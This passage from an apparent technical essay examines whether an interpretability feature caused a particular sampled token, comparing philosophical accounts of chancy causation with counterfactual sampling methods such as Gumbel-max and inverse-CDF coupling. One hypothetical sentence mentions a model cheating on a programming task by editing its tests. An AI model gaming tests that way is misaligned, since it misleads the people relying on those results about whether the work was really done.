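On this account, the ball went in because of the slice. A hole-in-one was fairly probable while the golfer might still hit the ball squarely, and became improbable when the golfer sliced it. But the ball left the club on a path toward the tree that would send it into the hole, so the probability then rose above its original level. The encyclopedia questions whether these are the natural probabilities to assign, and whether our verdict would change if they were different.

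The vase example raises a similar worry. If the second bullet had lost all chance of hitting the vase at some moment before it shattered, Eells's theory correctly rules that bullet out as a cause. Hitchcock objects that the story includes no mention of such a moment, and that we can reach our verdict without one. The bullet might have kept a tiny chance of swerving into the vase until the end. Requiring chances of exactly 0 or 1 is also awkward for a theory of chancy causation.

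We could require a physical process to connect cause and effect, but we would then need to say which processes count. A bullet connected only the first gunman to the vase, but light and sound from the second gun also reached it. Hitchcock argues that specifying the right processes will almost certainly bring probabilities or counterfactuals back in. Sober points out that energy transfer doesn't distinguish the squirrel from the defoliant either, because both transferred energy. Some causes also have no suitable process connecting them to their effects. If a bodyguard jumps in front of a bullet, she causes the target to survive, but nothing relevant passes from her to the target.

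More elaborate theories handle many of these cases, but Glynn argues in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* that they do so only by ruling out things that seem possible, such as prevention, causation by omission, and direct causes that lower the probability of their effects.

### What carries over to a sampled text token

Philosophers devised these replies for cases involving golf balls, bullets and tumors. Applying them to a sampled text token is an inference from their arguments, not a claim the philosophers made.

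The network performs many computations between the feature and the distribution, and researchers can record the activations in later layers and hold them fixed. Suppose the feature normally favors "yes" by activating a second feature, but on this prompt something else keeps the second feature off. This resembles Billy's miss, except that the network's computation involves no chance, so the distribution already reflects the failure. If the first feature has no other route to the output, switching it off on this prompt will leave the probability of "yes" unchanged.

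In the running example, switching the feature off lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.2, so the feature did influence the distribution. If it nevertheless failed to cause the "yes", as Billy's throw failed to break the bottle, it must have failed at the draw. But only sampling noise comes between the finished distribution and the draw, and there is no intermediate process like the flight of Billy's rock.

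Most of the replies therefore have little to work with:

- **Separating paths.** Researchers can measure how much each route through the network contributes to the probability of "yes". But all the routes meet in the distribution, and the result for each is another change in probability.
- **Following the probability over time.** Given the prompt, the chance of "yes" is 0.6 before the feature becomes active and 0.6 afterward, because the prompt already determines what the network will compute. Eells's theory comes closest to saying that the "yes" happened independently of the feature, and it would say the same about every other feature. It is more promising for longer texts, where each draw changes the chances of what comes later.
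- **Requiring a process.** An unbroken series of computations connects the feature to the output. But it does so whichever text token the sampler draws, and the same is true of features that made "yes" less likely.

We can easily name the alternative when describing a neural network feature's effect. The feature raised the probability of "yes" compared with being off, but might have lowered that probability compared with being twice as strong. Naming the alternative makes the distribution-level claim more precise, but doesn't establish that the feature caused a particular sampled output.

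Describing the effect more specifically helps when the effect is a broad class of outputs. Suppose a feature makes a model more likely to cheat on a programming task, but only by making it more likely to edit the tests. If the model cheats in some other way, the feature didn't cause the cheating, just as smoking didn't cause Barney's skin cancer. A single text token doesn't have subtypes of this kind, since every "yes" is the same vocabulary entry.

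We can add the random number behind the draw to our description. Suppose the sampler gives "yes" the range from 0 to 0.6 when the feature is on and from 0 to 0.2 when it is off. If the number was 0.37, the model would have output "no" without the feature. If it was 0.1, the model would have output "yes" either way. A description that includes the number is much like Suppes's description of the ball hitting the branch at exactly the right angle, because nobody could have given it before the draw. The comparison with and without the feature also depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers.

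### Whether anything further is needed

Some philosophers would not look for anything beyond the probabilities. Hitchcock illustrates the dispute with an example from James Woodward. A mouse is exposed to two carcinogens, each of which raises the probability of a tumor, and the mouse develops a tumor. Woodward asks why we should assume that both carcinogens caused it. Each sometimes fails to cause a tumor on its own, so one of them may have failed this time too.

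The philosopher Paul Humphreys replies that both chemicals contributed to the chance of a tumor, and after that "nothing else causal happens". Whether the tumor appears is pure chance. Lewis likewise rejects the assumption that, without one of the causes, the effect either definitely would or definitely would not have occurred. Hitchcock illustrates this view with two men who each put in a dollar to buy two lottery tickets in both their names. One ticket wins, but there is no fact about whose dollar paid for it.

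The view is most convincing for a case from physics. A source emits photons toward a filter that initially blocks all of them. Juan and Jennifer each push the source, and each push turns it by 30 degrees. One push alone would give a photon a 25% chance of getting through, and the two together give it a 75% chance. A photon gets through. Hitchcock thinks it would be a mistake to ask whether this was really due to Juan's push or to Jennifer's, because both pushes raised the chance and the rest was luck.

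To tell when this view is right, we need to know how the effect came about as well as the probabilities. In another of Hitchcock's examples, two people pull on a rope. Each person pulling alone would break it with probability 0.5, and together they break it with probability 0.75, the same figures as for the vase. Yet it seems wrong to credit one person's pull with breaking the rope, while it seems right to credit one gunman's shot with breaking the vase.

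A sampled text token resembles the photon in one important way, since nothing changes the probabilities once the network has computed them. If Humphreys and Lewis are right about such cases, the feature was a cause of the "yes" whether the random number was 0.37 or 0.1. The token-level claim then adds little to the distribution-level one, only that the feature was active and that "yes" came out. Researchers can check such a claim knowing only the sampler's probabilities, but this view treats the two draws alike, even though with this sampler the feature made a difference to only one of them.

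Under the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing hidden determines whether the photon gets through. But a computer normally produces its random numbers by a fixed calculation, and the number determines which text token the sampler picks. Hitchcock raises a related point about the law. If a pregnant woman's exposure to a chemical raises the risk of a birth defect and the child has the defect, American courts still ask whether the chemical caused it. Asking this separately makes sense if the probabilities reflect our ignorance of the details, but may be a mistake if they are irreducible.

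For a sampler, the missing detail is the random number, which a computer can store. Those who think chances are enough can still reply that the random number is only how the machine produces a chance and has no bearing on what the feature did. Anyone who wants a further fact about this particular "yes" has to include the random number in the causal explanation.

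## Writing the random draw into a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and, where chance plays a part, a noise term. Given values for the noise terms, the equations determine every other variable. We can then change one equation, keep the same noise values, and compute what would have happened instead.

Most of a language model already has this form, because the network computes its distribution by arithmetic. Only the draw is missing. Chatzi and colleagues add it by writing each step of generation as two equations:

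D = f(text so far)

T = s(D, U)

Here D is the distribution, T is the text token and U is the sampling noise. The network's architecture and weights determine f, and the sampler determines s. Each step has its own noise, independent of the text. Switching off a feature changes D but not s or U.

### Two samplers as equations

Inverse-CDF sampling is named after the cumulative distribution function, a running total of probabilities. The sampler takes one random number U between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities of the text tokens in a fixed order, and returns the first text token at which the total exceeds U. Each text token therefore has an interval as long as its probability. If text tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then A has the interval from 0 to 0.6, B the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, and C the interval from 0.8 to 1, so a random number of 0.7 yields B. The sampler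 that gave "yes" the range from 0 to 0.6 also worked this way.

Gumbel-max sampling needs a separate random number for every text token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws each number u(v) uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it to

g(v) = −ln(−ln u(v))

The result follows a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The sampler then applies the equation

T = the text token v with the largest z(v) + g(v)

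where z(v) is the logit, divided by the temperature if that is not 1. Log probabilities work as well as logits, since the two differ by the same constant for every text token.

This procedure gives each text token its softmax probability, which we can see by picturing a race. The quantity e(v) = −ln u(v) has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so it behaves like a random waiting time. Since g(v) = −ln e(v), the text token with the largest score is the one with the smallest e(v)/P(v). This ratio is the token's finishing time, and it tends to be shorter for more probable text tokens. When finishing times are exponential, each runner's chance of finishing first is proportional to its speed, which here is P(v).

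### Infer, intervene, recompute

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Make the change, leaving the other equations as they are.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise.

In the running example, an inverse-CDF sampler that lists "yes" first outputs "yes" when U is below 0.6. The model output "yes", so U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. Switching the feature off shrinks the interval for "yes" to between 0 and 0.2. A third of the possible values of U lie there, so the probability that the model would still have output "yes" is 1/3. If we skipped the first step, we would get 0.2, the ordinary probability of "yes" with the feature off.

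If someone recorded U, there is nothing to infer, and the answer is a definite "yes" or "no".

If we change nothing, the method also reproduces the original output from the inferred noise. *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models* (Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel, 2026) proves this for a Gumbel-max model.

### Recovering the noise or keeping it

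Many noise values produce the same token, so you can't tell from the output alone which value occurred. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, note that finding the exact noise requires either an equation that can be solved for a unique noise value or recording the noise during generation.

Ravfogel and colleagues deal with texts for which nobody kept records. Their method, hindsight Gumbel sampling, draws noise at random from among the values that would have produced the text. For each text token in it, they:

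1. draw the winning score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp z(v);
2. draw a score for every other text token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, allowing only values below the winning score;
3. subtract each logit from the corresponding score, which leaves the noise.

The first step works because the highest score is independent of which token has it. To generate the counterfactual text, they add this noise to the new logits and choose the token with the largest total at each position. If the new text is longer than the original, they use fresh noise for the extra positions.

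Suppose the sampler drew B when A, B and C had probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and switching a feature off changes these to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. One pass of the method might go as follows, using log probabilities as the logits:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, feature on | −0.51 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Score drawn in hindsight | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| Noise (score minus log probability) | 0.61 | 2.41 | 0.71 |
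| Log probability, feature off | −0.92 | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| New score | −0.31 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

B wins again, but narrowly. If the score drawn for C had been −0.50 instead of −0.90, C would have won with a new score of 0.42. A single pass gives one possible counterfactual, and researchers need many passes to estimate how probable each one is.

Keeping the noise avoids this uncertainty. Recording every Gumbel value would take one number per vocabulary entry at every step, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator instead. In PyTorch, this state takes 16 integers per step, and the program can regenerate all the Gumbel values from it. If generation restarts partway through a text, reusing only the original seed would match the random numbers to the wrong steps. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, records the Gumbel values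 and adds them to the changed logits. The same noise can also be used to sample from two different models, as in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), which pairs a small Llama model with a larger one.

### Three text tokens, five answers

The choice of sampler does not matter in the yes-or-no example. Sinnott and colleagues point out that with two outcomes, Gumbel-max amounts to comparing a single uniform number with a threshold. The probability that "yes" would have stayed "yes" is 1/3 under Gumbel-max and under inverse-CDF sampling with the outcomes in either order.

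With three text tokens the agreement ends. Take the probabilities from the table again:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Feature off | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The feature was on and the sampler drew B. What would it have drawn with the feature off?

Under inverse-CDF sampling in the order A, B, C, drawing B means that U was between 0.6 and 0.8. With the feature off, A has the interval from 0 to 0.4, B has the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, and C has everything above 0.5, so every draw that gave B would instead give C.

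If the order is instead B, A, C, the draw of B means that U was between 0 and 0.2. With the feature off, B's interval runs from 0 to 0.1, so half of these draws stay B. The other half become A, whose interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5. If C comes second instead, they become C.

With Gumbel-max, B beats A when the feature is on if e(A) is more than 3 times e(B), since A is three times as probable as B. With the feature off, A is four times as probable, so e(A) has to be more than 4 times e(B). To win both races, B has to meet the stricter condition against each rival. The multiples for C are 1 and 5, so e(C) has to be more than 5 times e(B). Together, these conditions are equivalent to B winning a single race in which B, A and C have speeds 1, 4 and 5, which happens with probability 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 0.1. The sampler draws B with probability 0.2 when the feature is on, so half of those draws would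 still be B with the feature off.

Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove the general formula. If P and Q are the two distributions, the probability of drawing text token i from both is

1 / (1 + Σ max(P(j)/P(i), Q(j)/Q(i)))

where the sum runs over every other text token j. Applying it to A and C as well fills in the rest of the picture: about 6% of the B's become A and 44% become C.

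Finally, suppose the sampler makes a new, independent draw with the feature off. That draw has a one in ten chance of being B, regardless of the original result.

| Mechanism | Stays B | Becomes A | Becomes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Inverse-CDF, order B, A, C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Inverse-CDF, order B, C, A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 6% | 44% |
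| Independent redraw | 10% | 40% | 50% |

All five mechanisms produce the same probabilities as each other, whether the feature is on or off. The order of the vocabulary alone can determine whether B always changes or stays the same half the time. That order is normally an arbitrary result of how engineers numbered the tokens.

Inferring the noise can also raise or lower the probability of B. With the feature off, B ordinarily has a probability of 0.1. Once we know the original run produced B, Gumbel-max sampling raises this to 0.5, while inverse-CDF sampling in the order A, B, C lowers it to zero. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Gumbel-max always favors the observed text token in this way.

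### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, faced this problem in medicine. They wanted to identify simulated sepsis patients who would have fared differently under another treatment policy, so that doctors could review those cases. They found some answers from inverse-CDF sampling hard to accept. In the order A, B, C, for instance, a random number of 0.45 yields A with the feature on and B with it off. It seems odd that switching the feature off changes the output from A to B when it cuts the probability of A by only a third and that of B by half.

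They proposed a condition to rule this out. Suppose the sampler drew i from P. A mechanism has counterfactual stability if the draw from Q can be a different text token j only when

Q(j)/P(j) > Q(i)/P(i)

Token j can replace token i only if j's probability was multiplied by a larger factor than i's. If no other token has a larger factor than i, i must stay. In the example, the factors are 0.67 for A, 0.5 for B and 2.5 for C, so a C always stays C.

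Gumbel-max has this property because the noise cancels. If i won the first time and j the second, then

ln P(i) + g(i) > ln P(j) + g(j)

ln Q(i) + g(i) < ln Q(j) + g(j)

Subtracting the first line from the second removes both noise terms and leaves ln(Q(i)/P(i)) < ln(Q(j)/P(j)), which is the condition for j to replace i.

In the example, B has the smallest factor, so a stable mechanism cannot turn an A or a C into a B when the feature is turned off. The 10% of draws that are B with the feature off must therefore all come from the 20% that were B with it on, so exactly half of the original B's remain B under any stable mechanism.

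But stability doesn't determine what happens to the other half. Both orders that list B first satisfy the condition for this pair of distributions, yet one turns all the displaced B's into A and the other turns them all into C. Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any mechanism besides Gumbel-max is stable for every pair of distributions. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, showed that Gumbel-max is not the only mechanism that satisfies the condition. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore uses stability to derive upper and lower limits on counterfactual probabilities instead of single values.

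Haugh and Singal also question whether stability is the right requirement. In their example, patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if untreated, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 if treated. One untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, so with treatment this patient should have had "better" or "best". But stability allows "bad", because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves the probability of "bad" the same. Gumbel-max gives "bad" a probability of about 6% by Lorberbom and colleagues' formula, while inverse-CDF sampling in the order bad, better, best gives it a probability of zero.

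Order matters here because the outcomes can be ranked from worse to better. Most of a language model's vocabulary has no such order, but some sets of answers do, such as the confidence ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain" in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. For a question about ratings, inverse-CDF sampling with the ratings in their natural order may be the more sensible model.

Truncation causes another difficulty. Chatzi and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max may lose its stability under top-k or top-p sampling. Suppose k is 2 and the full distributions are:

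| | A | B | C | Text tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A and B |
| Feature off | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | A and C |

The sampler draws B with the feature on. Turning the feature off multiplies the probability of B by 0.83 and that of A by 0.80, so a stable mechanism could not replace B with A. But C now overtakes B and pushes it out of the top two, so the sampler must draw either A or C, and for some values of the noise it draws A. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.7 keeps the same tokens and has the same problem.

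Ravfogel and colleagues treat truncation as part of the network's computation. They set the logits of excluded tokens to a very large negative number before adding the noise. Stability then holds for the truncated distributions, in which the probability of B has dropped to zero. So whether a sampler with truncation counts as stable depends on which distributions we compare.

### Why more runs do not settle it

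We cannot identify the right mechanism by collecting more data, because no single run shows the outcome both with the feature on and with it off. The mechanisms differ only in how they pair these two outcomes. Each pairing is a coupling, which is a joint distribution over both outcomes whose marginals are the two separate distributions. In general, infinitely many couplings have the same marginals.

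Beckers gives an example with only two outcomes. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.4 with a feature on and 0.5 with it off. (The numbers are illustrative.) Here are two ways to divide up the possible values of the noise:

| What the noise leads to | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only with the feature on | 40% | 0% |
| "Yes" only with the feature off | 50% | 10% |
| "Yes" either way | 0% | 40% |
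| "No" either way | 10% | 50% |

Both causal models give the right probabilities. But if the network outputs "yes" with the feature on, the first model implies that it would certainly have output "no" with the feature off, while the second implies that it would certainly have output "yes" again. Inverse-CDF and Gumbel-max sampling both match the second model. These methods are monotonic, meaning that raising the probability of "yes" never turns a "yes" into a "no". With two outcomes, assuming monotonicity selects a single coupling, but data on the two probabilities cannot test that assumption.

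Sinnott and colleagues measured how much the wrong coupling affects counterfactual estimates, using simulations where they knew the true counterfactuals. When they applied Gumbel-max to outcomes with a natural order, the error roughly tripled, even though the model fitted the observed data about as well. With more training data, the fitted equation converged on the true one, but the counterfactual error leveled off.

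Some researchers therefore look for other reasons to prefer a mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues appeal to psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which each option has a fixed score, independent noise from the same distribution is added to every score, and the highest total wins. If there are more than two options and the choice probabilities follow softmax, the noise in this model has to be Gumbel noise, which makes the mechanism Gumbel-max. But Ravfogel and colleagues describe this mainly as an appeal to precedent. Inverse-CDF sampling also produces the same probabilities without having Thurstone's form.

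Lorberbom and colleagues instead choose the mechanism that works best for a given purpose, such as keeping the outcome the same as often as possible. In the A, B, C example, the two draws could agree at most 70% of the time, which is the sum of the smaller of each text token's two probabilities (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2). With Gumbel-max, they agree 68.7% of the time. Gumbel-max always achieves at least half of the maximum agreement rate, but Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single sampler can achieve the maximum for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. A sampler has to turn its noise into a text token without information about the other distribution.

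They therefore train mechanisms on the kinds of comparison they care about. One mechanism first draws a hidden category, independently of the distribution, and then applies Gumbel-max to a separate distribution for that category. A neural network learns these separate distributions, which must average to the original one. Suppose there are two equally likely categories. With the feature on, "yes" has a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. With the feature off, the probabilities are 0 and 0.4. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2, but when the feature is turned off, a "yes" has a 1/4 chance of staying "yes" instead of 1/3.

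In their experiments, the aim was to estimate the difference in average reward between two conditions with as little variance as possible. The best mechanism depended on the rewards:

| Rewards | Gumbel-max | Inverse-CDF | Learned mechanism | Best possible coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise steadily with the outcome's number | 14.02 | 8.14 | 8.76 | 8.14 |
| Go up and down irregularly | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

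Low variance is a good reason to use a mechanism for estimating an average, because every valid coupling gives the same average in the long run, but it is a much weaker reason to believe what the mechanism implies about one particular draw. Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find their approach unprincipled, since no experiment can confirm or reject the choice of mechanism, but they think it gives modelers both the freedom and the responsibility to choose suitable criteria.

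## Is there a fact about which word would have been drawn?

In the running example, the model output "yes", and switching the feature off would have lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.2. Researchers who keep the sampling noise fixed put the chance that the model would still have output "yes" at 1/3. On Beckers's view, extended to features, the chance is 0.2, the ordinary probability of "yes" with the feature off. Both sides accept the same two distributions but disagree about whether anything from the original draw carries over to the imagined one.

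*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) offers a neutral way to describe this disagreement. It treats the actual and the imagined situation as two "worlds" and lets the modeler choose how much information they share. At one extreme the worlds are independent, which corresponds to a new draw. At the other extreme they are synchronised. Keeping the noise fixed synchronises the random numbers, but the outputs can still differ because the distributions differ. The framework can express either position, so choosing between them requires other reasons.

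### The case for keeping the noise fixed

Chatzi and colleagues want to know what a model would have produced if one thing had changed and the sampler had behaved as before. They use Gumbel-max because it has counterfactual stability. In their illustration, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the sampler draws A. A change then raises the probability of A to 0.7. Under Gumbel-max, the sampler would certainly have drawn A again. A new draw would have produced B three times in ten, even though the change only favored A.

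Ravfogel and colleagues also have a practical reason for reusing the noise, which is to test whether methods of modifying a model have side effects. One of these methods, MEMIT, edits a single fact, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise behind each continuation, and reused it with the edited model. The two versions differed by a normalized edit distance of about 10–15%. With new random numbers, the sentences would have been very different even if the edit were harmless, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of the edit from the effect of the new draws.

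Neither reason singles out Gumbel-max, since other mechanisms are stable too. The appeal to Thurstone's model of choice does, but Thurstone was describing how people make judgments, so the appeal can justify a modeling choice without establishing what a particular piece of software would have done.

### Beckers's objections

Beckers objects that this approach changes the system it is supposed to describe. If the software uses some other sampler, replacing it with Gumbel-max preserves the probabilities but changes which random numbers lead to which token, so the resulting counterfactuals are about the replacement. Beckers finds the approach ambiguous because it treats the sampler's details as important enough to include in the causal model, but also as replaceable without changing the language model.

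This objection is weaker when a Gumbel-max sampler produced the original text, as in Chatzi and colleagues' experiments, and stronger when researchers infer Gumbel noise for a text that came from another sampler.

Beckers also argues that stability biases counterfactuals toward the actual output. Suppose an outcome has 1,000 equally likely values, both before and after some change, and the actual value was 1. Any stable mechanism must give 1 again with certainty, while a new draw would give 1 with probability 1/1,000. Someone who thinks the noise exists will not call this a bias, because the value 1 is evidence about the noise, and a stable mechanism with the same noise and the same probabilities gives the same result. If there is no such noise, the preference for 1 has no basis.

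The preference for the actual output can also make counterfactual explanations harder to find. Such an explanation identifies a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

Gumbel-max also has effects that stability doesn't explain. In an example that Beckers borrows, A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and B occurs. After the change, A has 0.4, C has 0.6, and B is impossible. Stability allows both A and C. A new draw gives A a probability of 0.4 and C 0.6, but Gumbel-max gives A about 0.35 and C about 0.65. For people who want only stability, Beckers suggests a new draw from the outcomes that stability allows.

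In the running example, this suggestion gives the wrong frequency of "yes" with the feature off. If the model output "yes", stability allows either answer, so the new draw is "yes" with probability 0.2. If the model output "no", stability rules out "yes", so the answer stays "no". Averaged over many runs, "yes" would have come out 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, of the time. But an experimenter who switches the feature off gets "yes" 20% of the time. Shared noise gives the right average, since 0.6 × 1/3 is 0.2. Beckers could accept the mismatch, because the restricted draw is meant to answer what the output might have been if it had also been close to the actual one. But that question is narrower than the one we ask when we want to know what the feature caused.

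### The literal and the idealised reading

Beckers describes two consistent ways to interpret a language model that samples. The literal reading takes into account that the model runs on a deterministic machine. Its random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting value, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. The seed may come from the clock, or a programmer may have set it in the code. The seed and the rest of the program together determine a single token, so there is a definite answer about which token would have been drawn from a different distribution.

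The idealised reading ignores how the machine produces its random numbers and treats each token as the result of real chance.

To work out counterfactuals on the idealised reading, Beckers uses a causal model without noise terms. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets an equation give several possible values for a variable instead of one. To find out what would have happened after a change, we go through the variables in causal order:

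- If a variable's direct causes all have their actual values, it keeps its actual value.
- If any of them has changed, the variable could take any value that its equation allows for the new causes.

In a probabilistic model, the second rule gives each value its ordinary probability under the new causes. The rationale is that we can learn from the actual outcome only what these causes led to on this occasion, not what other causes would have led to.

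In a language model, changing the prompt changes the direct causes of every text token in the output, so the second rule applies to all of them. Beckers proves that in this case, rerunning the model on the new prompt gives exactly the right counterfactual distribution. This works even for commercial models whose samplers are secret.

Beckers prefers the idealised reading because the literal one makes counterfactuals depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the seed comes from the clock and someone used the model on a Tuesday. On the literal reading, what the model would have output with a different prompt may be completely different from what it would have output with that same prompt on Wednesday. Computer scientists usually interpret programs that use random numbers as operations on probabilities, regardless of which generator produces the numbers, and Beckers thinks we should treat language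 models the same way.

This is a good reason not to use literal counterfactuals to explain how a model behaves in general. It is a weaker reason to reject them when we ask about a single output from a particular day, because then we don't need to vary the day.

### What has to stay the same

The literal reading gives a definite answer only once we decide which parts of the program to hold fixed. Fixing the seed alone is not enough, because the random number generator must also be in the same state at each step as in the original run.

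The answer also depends on the order of the vocabulary, which the program determines on the literal reading. Suppose a simple sampler lists the text tokens from most to least probable before each draw. With the feature on, "yes" comes first and covers the range from 0 to 0.6. With the feature off, "no" comes first and covers the range from 0 to 0.8. Every random number that led to "yes" now leads to "no", so the chance that the model would still have output "yes" is zero, instead of the 1/3 we get if "yes" stays first. In this case we can't hold both the sorting rule and the order fixed. The literal reading holds the rule fixed because it is part of the program, so its answer is zero.

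Rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can also slightly move the boundary between two ranges. If the random number lies almost exactly on the boundary, the word that would have been drawn depends on how many requests the server was processing at the time, including those from other users. This will rarely affect any given text token.

Speculative decoding shows how much the route from noise to output can matter. It is a way of making a large model faster with the help of a small "draft" model. In its standard form, it works as follows:

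1. The draft model proposes a text token by sampling from its own distribution.
2. The large model computes its own probability for that text token. If this is at least as high as the draft model's, the software accepts the proposal. If it is lower, the software accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
3. After a rejection, the software draws from the text tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference.

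In practice, the draft model proposes several tokens in a row and the large model checks them together. The output has exactly the large model's distribution, however bad the draft model is. A bad draft model only causes more rejections, which waste time.

In the earlier example with three text tokens, the large model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with the feature on, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 with it off. The output was B. The feature belongs to the large model, so switching it off doesn't affect the draft model's proposals. We hold every random number fixed.

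Suppose first that the draft model's probabilities are also 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the feature on, the software accepts every proposal, so the draft model must have proposed B. With the feature off, the large model's probability for B is half the draft model's, so the software accepts B half the time. After a rejection it always draws C, the only token that is more probable under the large model than under the draft model.

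Now suppose that the draft model gives A a probability of 0.8 and C 0.2, and never proposes B. With the feature on, the software can output B only after rejecting A, which it does a quarter of the time when A is proposed. With the feature off, the software rejects A in all of these cases and in others. It then draws B a quarter of the time and C three quarters.

| Draft model's probabilities for A, B and C | Stays B | Becomes A | Becomes C |
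|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Replacing the draft model does not change the output probabilities, with the feature on or off, but it halves the chance that B would have stayed B. The second row also violates counterfactual stability, under which exactly half of the B's would stay. An operator could make this replacement and no user could detect it from the outputs. The replacement also affects how many random numbers the software uses, since each rejection requires another draw. An intervention that changes which proposals the software accepts can therefore change which random numbers are used for later tokens, even if the seed is the same.

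Beckers would treat cases like this as a reason to ignore the implementation. But the literal question still has an answer for each draft model, which follows from the program and its random numbers.

### When the probability barely changes

The idealised reading has its own difficulty when an intervention has almost no effect. Suppose the sampler drew "yes", which had probability 0.6, and switching off a minor feature would have lowered that probability to 0.599. With the feature off, a new draw gives "no" with probability 0.401, but with shared Gumbel noise the probability of "no" is 1 − 0.599/0.6, or about 0.002.

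If the intervention had changed nothing on which the draw depends, Beckers's first rule would apply and the model would certainly have output "yes". The chance of a different answer therefore jumps from zero to 0.401 as soon as the probability of "yes" moves at all. After that it rises slowly:

| Probability of "yes" after the intervention | Chance of "no" with a new draw | Chance of "no" with shared Gumbel noise |
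|---|---|---|
| 0.6, nothing changed | 0 | 0 |
| 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Beckers discusses changes to the prompt and leaves changes inside the model to future work, so this example extends the theory beyond its stated scope. But the same jump can occur with prompts, if adding a space at the end moves a probability from 0.6 to 0.599. Restricting the new draw to outcomes consistent with stability doesn't remove the jump either. The probability of "no" has risen relative to that of "yes", so drawing "no" is consistent with stability and still has a probability of 0.401.

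A defender of real chance can accept the jump. If nothing about the original draw carries over, we need a new draw whether the distribution changes slightly or a lot. But the chance of a different answer is then a poor measure of the feature's effect, since the minor feature scores 0.401 although it hardly affected anything. We could correct for this by subtracting 0.4, the chance of "no" when we rerun the unchanged model. The minor feature then scores 0.001, and the feature in the running example scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. These scores are just the changes in the probability of "yes", which we already knew from the distribution-level claim.

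The result also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose switching off a feature leaves the distribution unchanged. If the model has an arrow directly from the feature to the text token, one of the text token's direct causes has changed, so under Beckers's rules the token must be drawn again. If the model includes the distribution as a variable between them, the text token's only direct cause is unchanged, so the token remains "yes". Including the distribution seems right, since the sampler receives nothing else from the network.

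### Morgenbesser's coin

Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle, credited to Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone is about to toss a coin, and the result is pure chance. You decline to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet, you would have won. But the coin could have landed either way, so why assume that it would still have landed heads if you had bet?

Your bet would presumably not have influenced the toss. If accepting the bet would have meant that someone else tossed the coin, it is much less clear that you would have won.

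Beckers's rules fit these reactions. The toss doesn't depend on the bet, so its result would have been the same if the bet had been different. If someone else had tossed the coin, one of the toss's causes would have been different, so either result would have been possible.

Whether switching off a feature is more like placing a bet or like having someone else toss the coin depends on which variables the causal model includes. If it contains only the distribution and the text token, it is like having someone else toss, because the token depends on the distribution, which has changed. If we also include the random number as a variable, it is like placing a bet, with the number as the coin. Switching off the feature doesn't affect the number, so by Beckers's rule the number keeps its actual value, and that value determines whether the "yes" would have stayed.

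So the new draw comes from leaving the random number out of the model, not from chance itself. A number from a quantum device would give the same result as one from a pseudo-random generator, as long as switching off the feature did not change when the software read the device.

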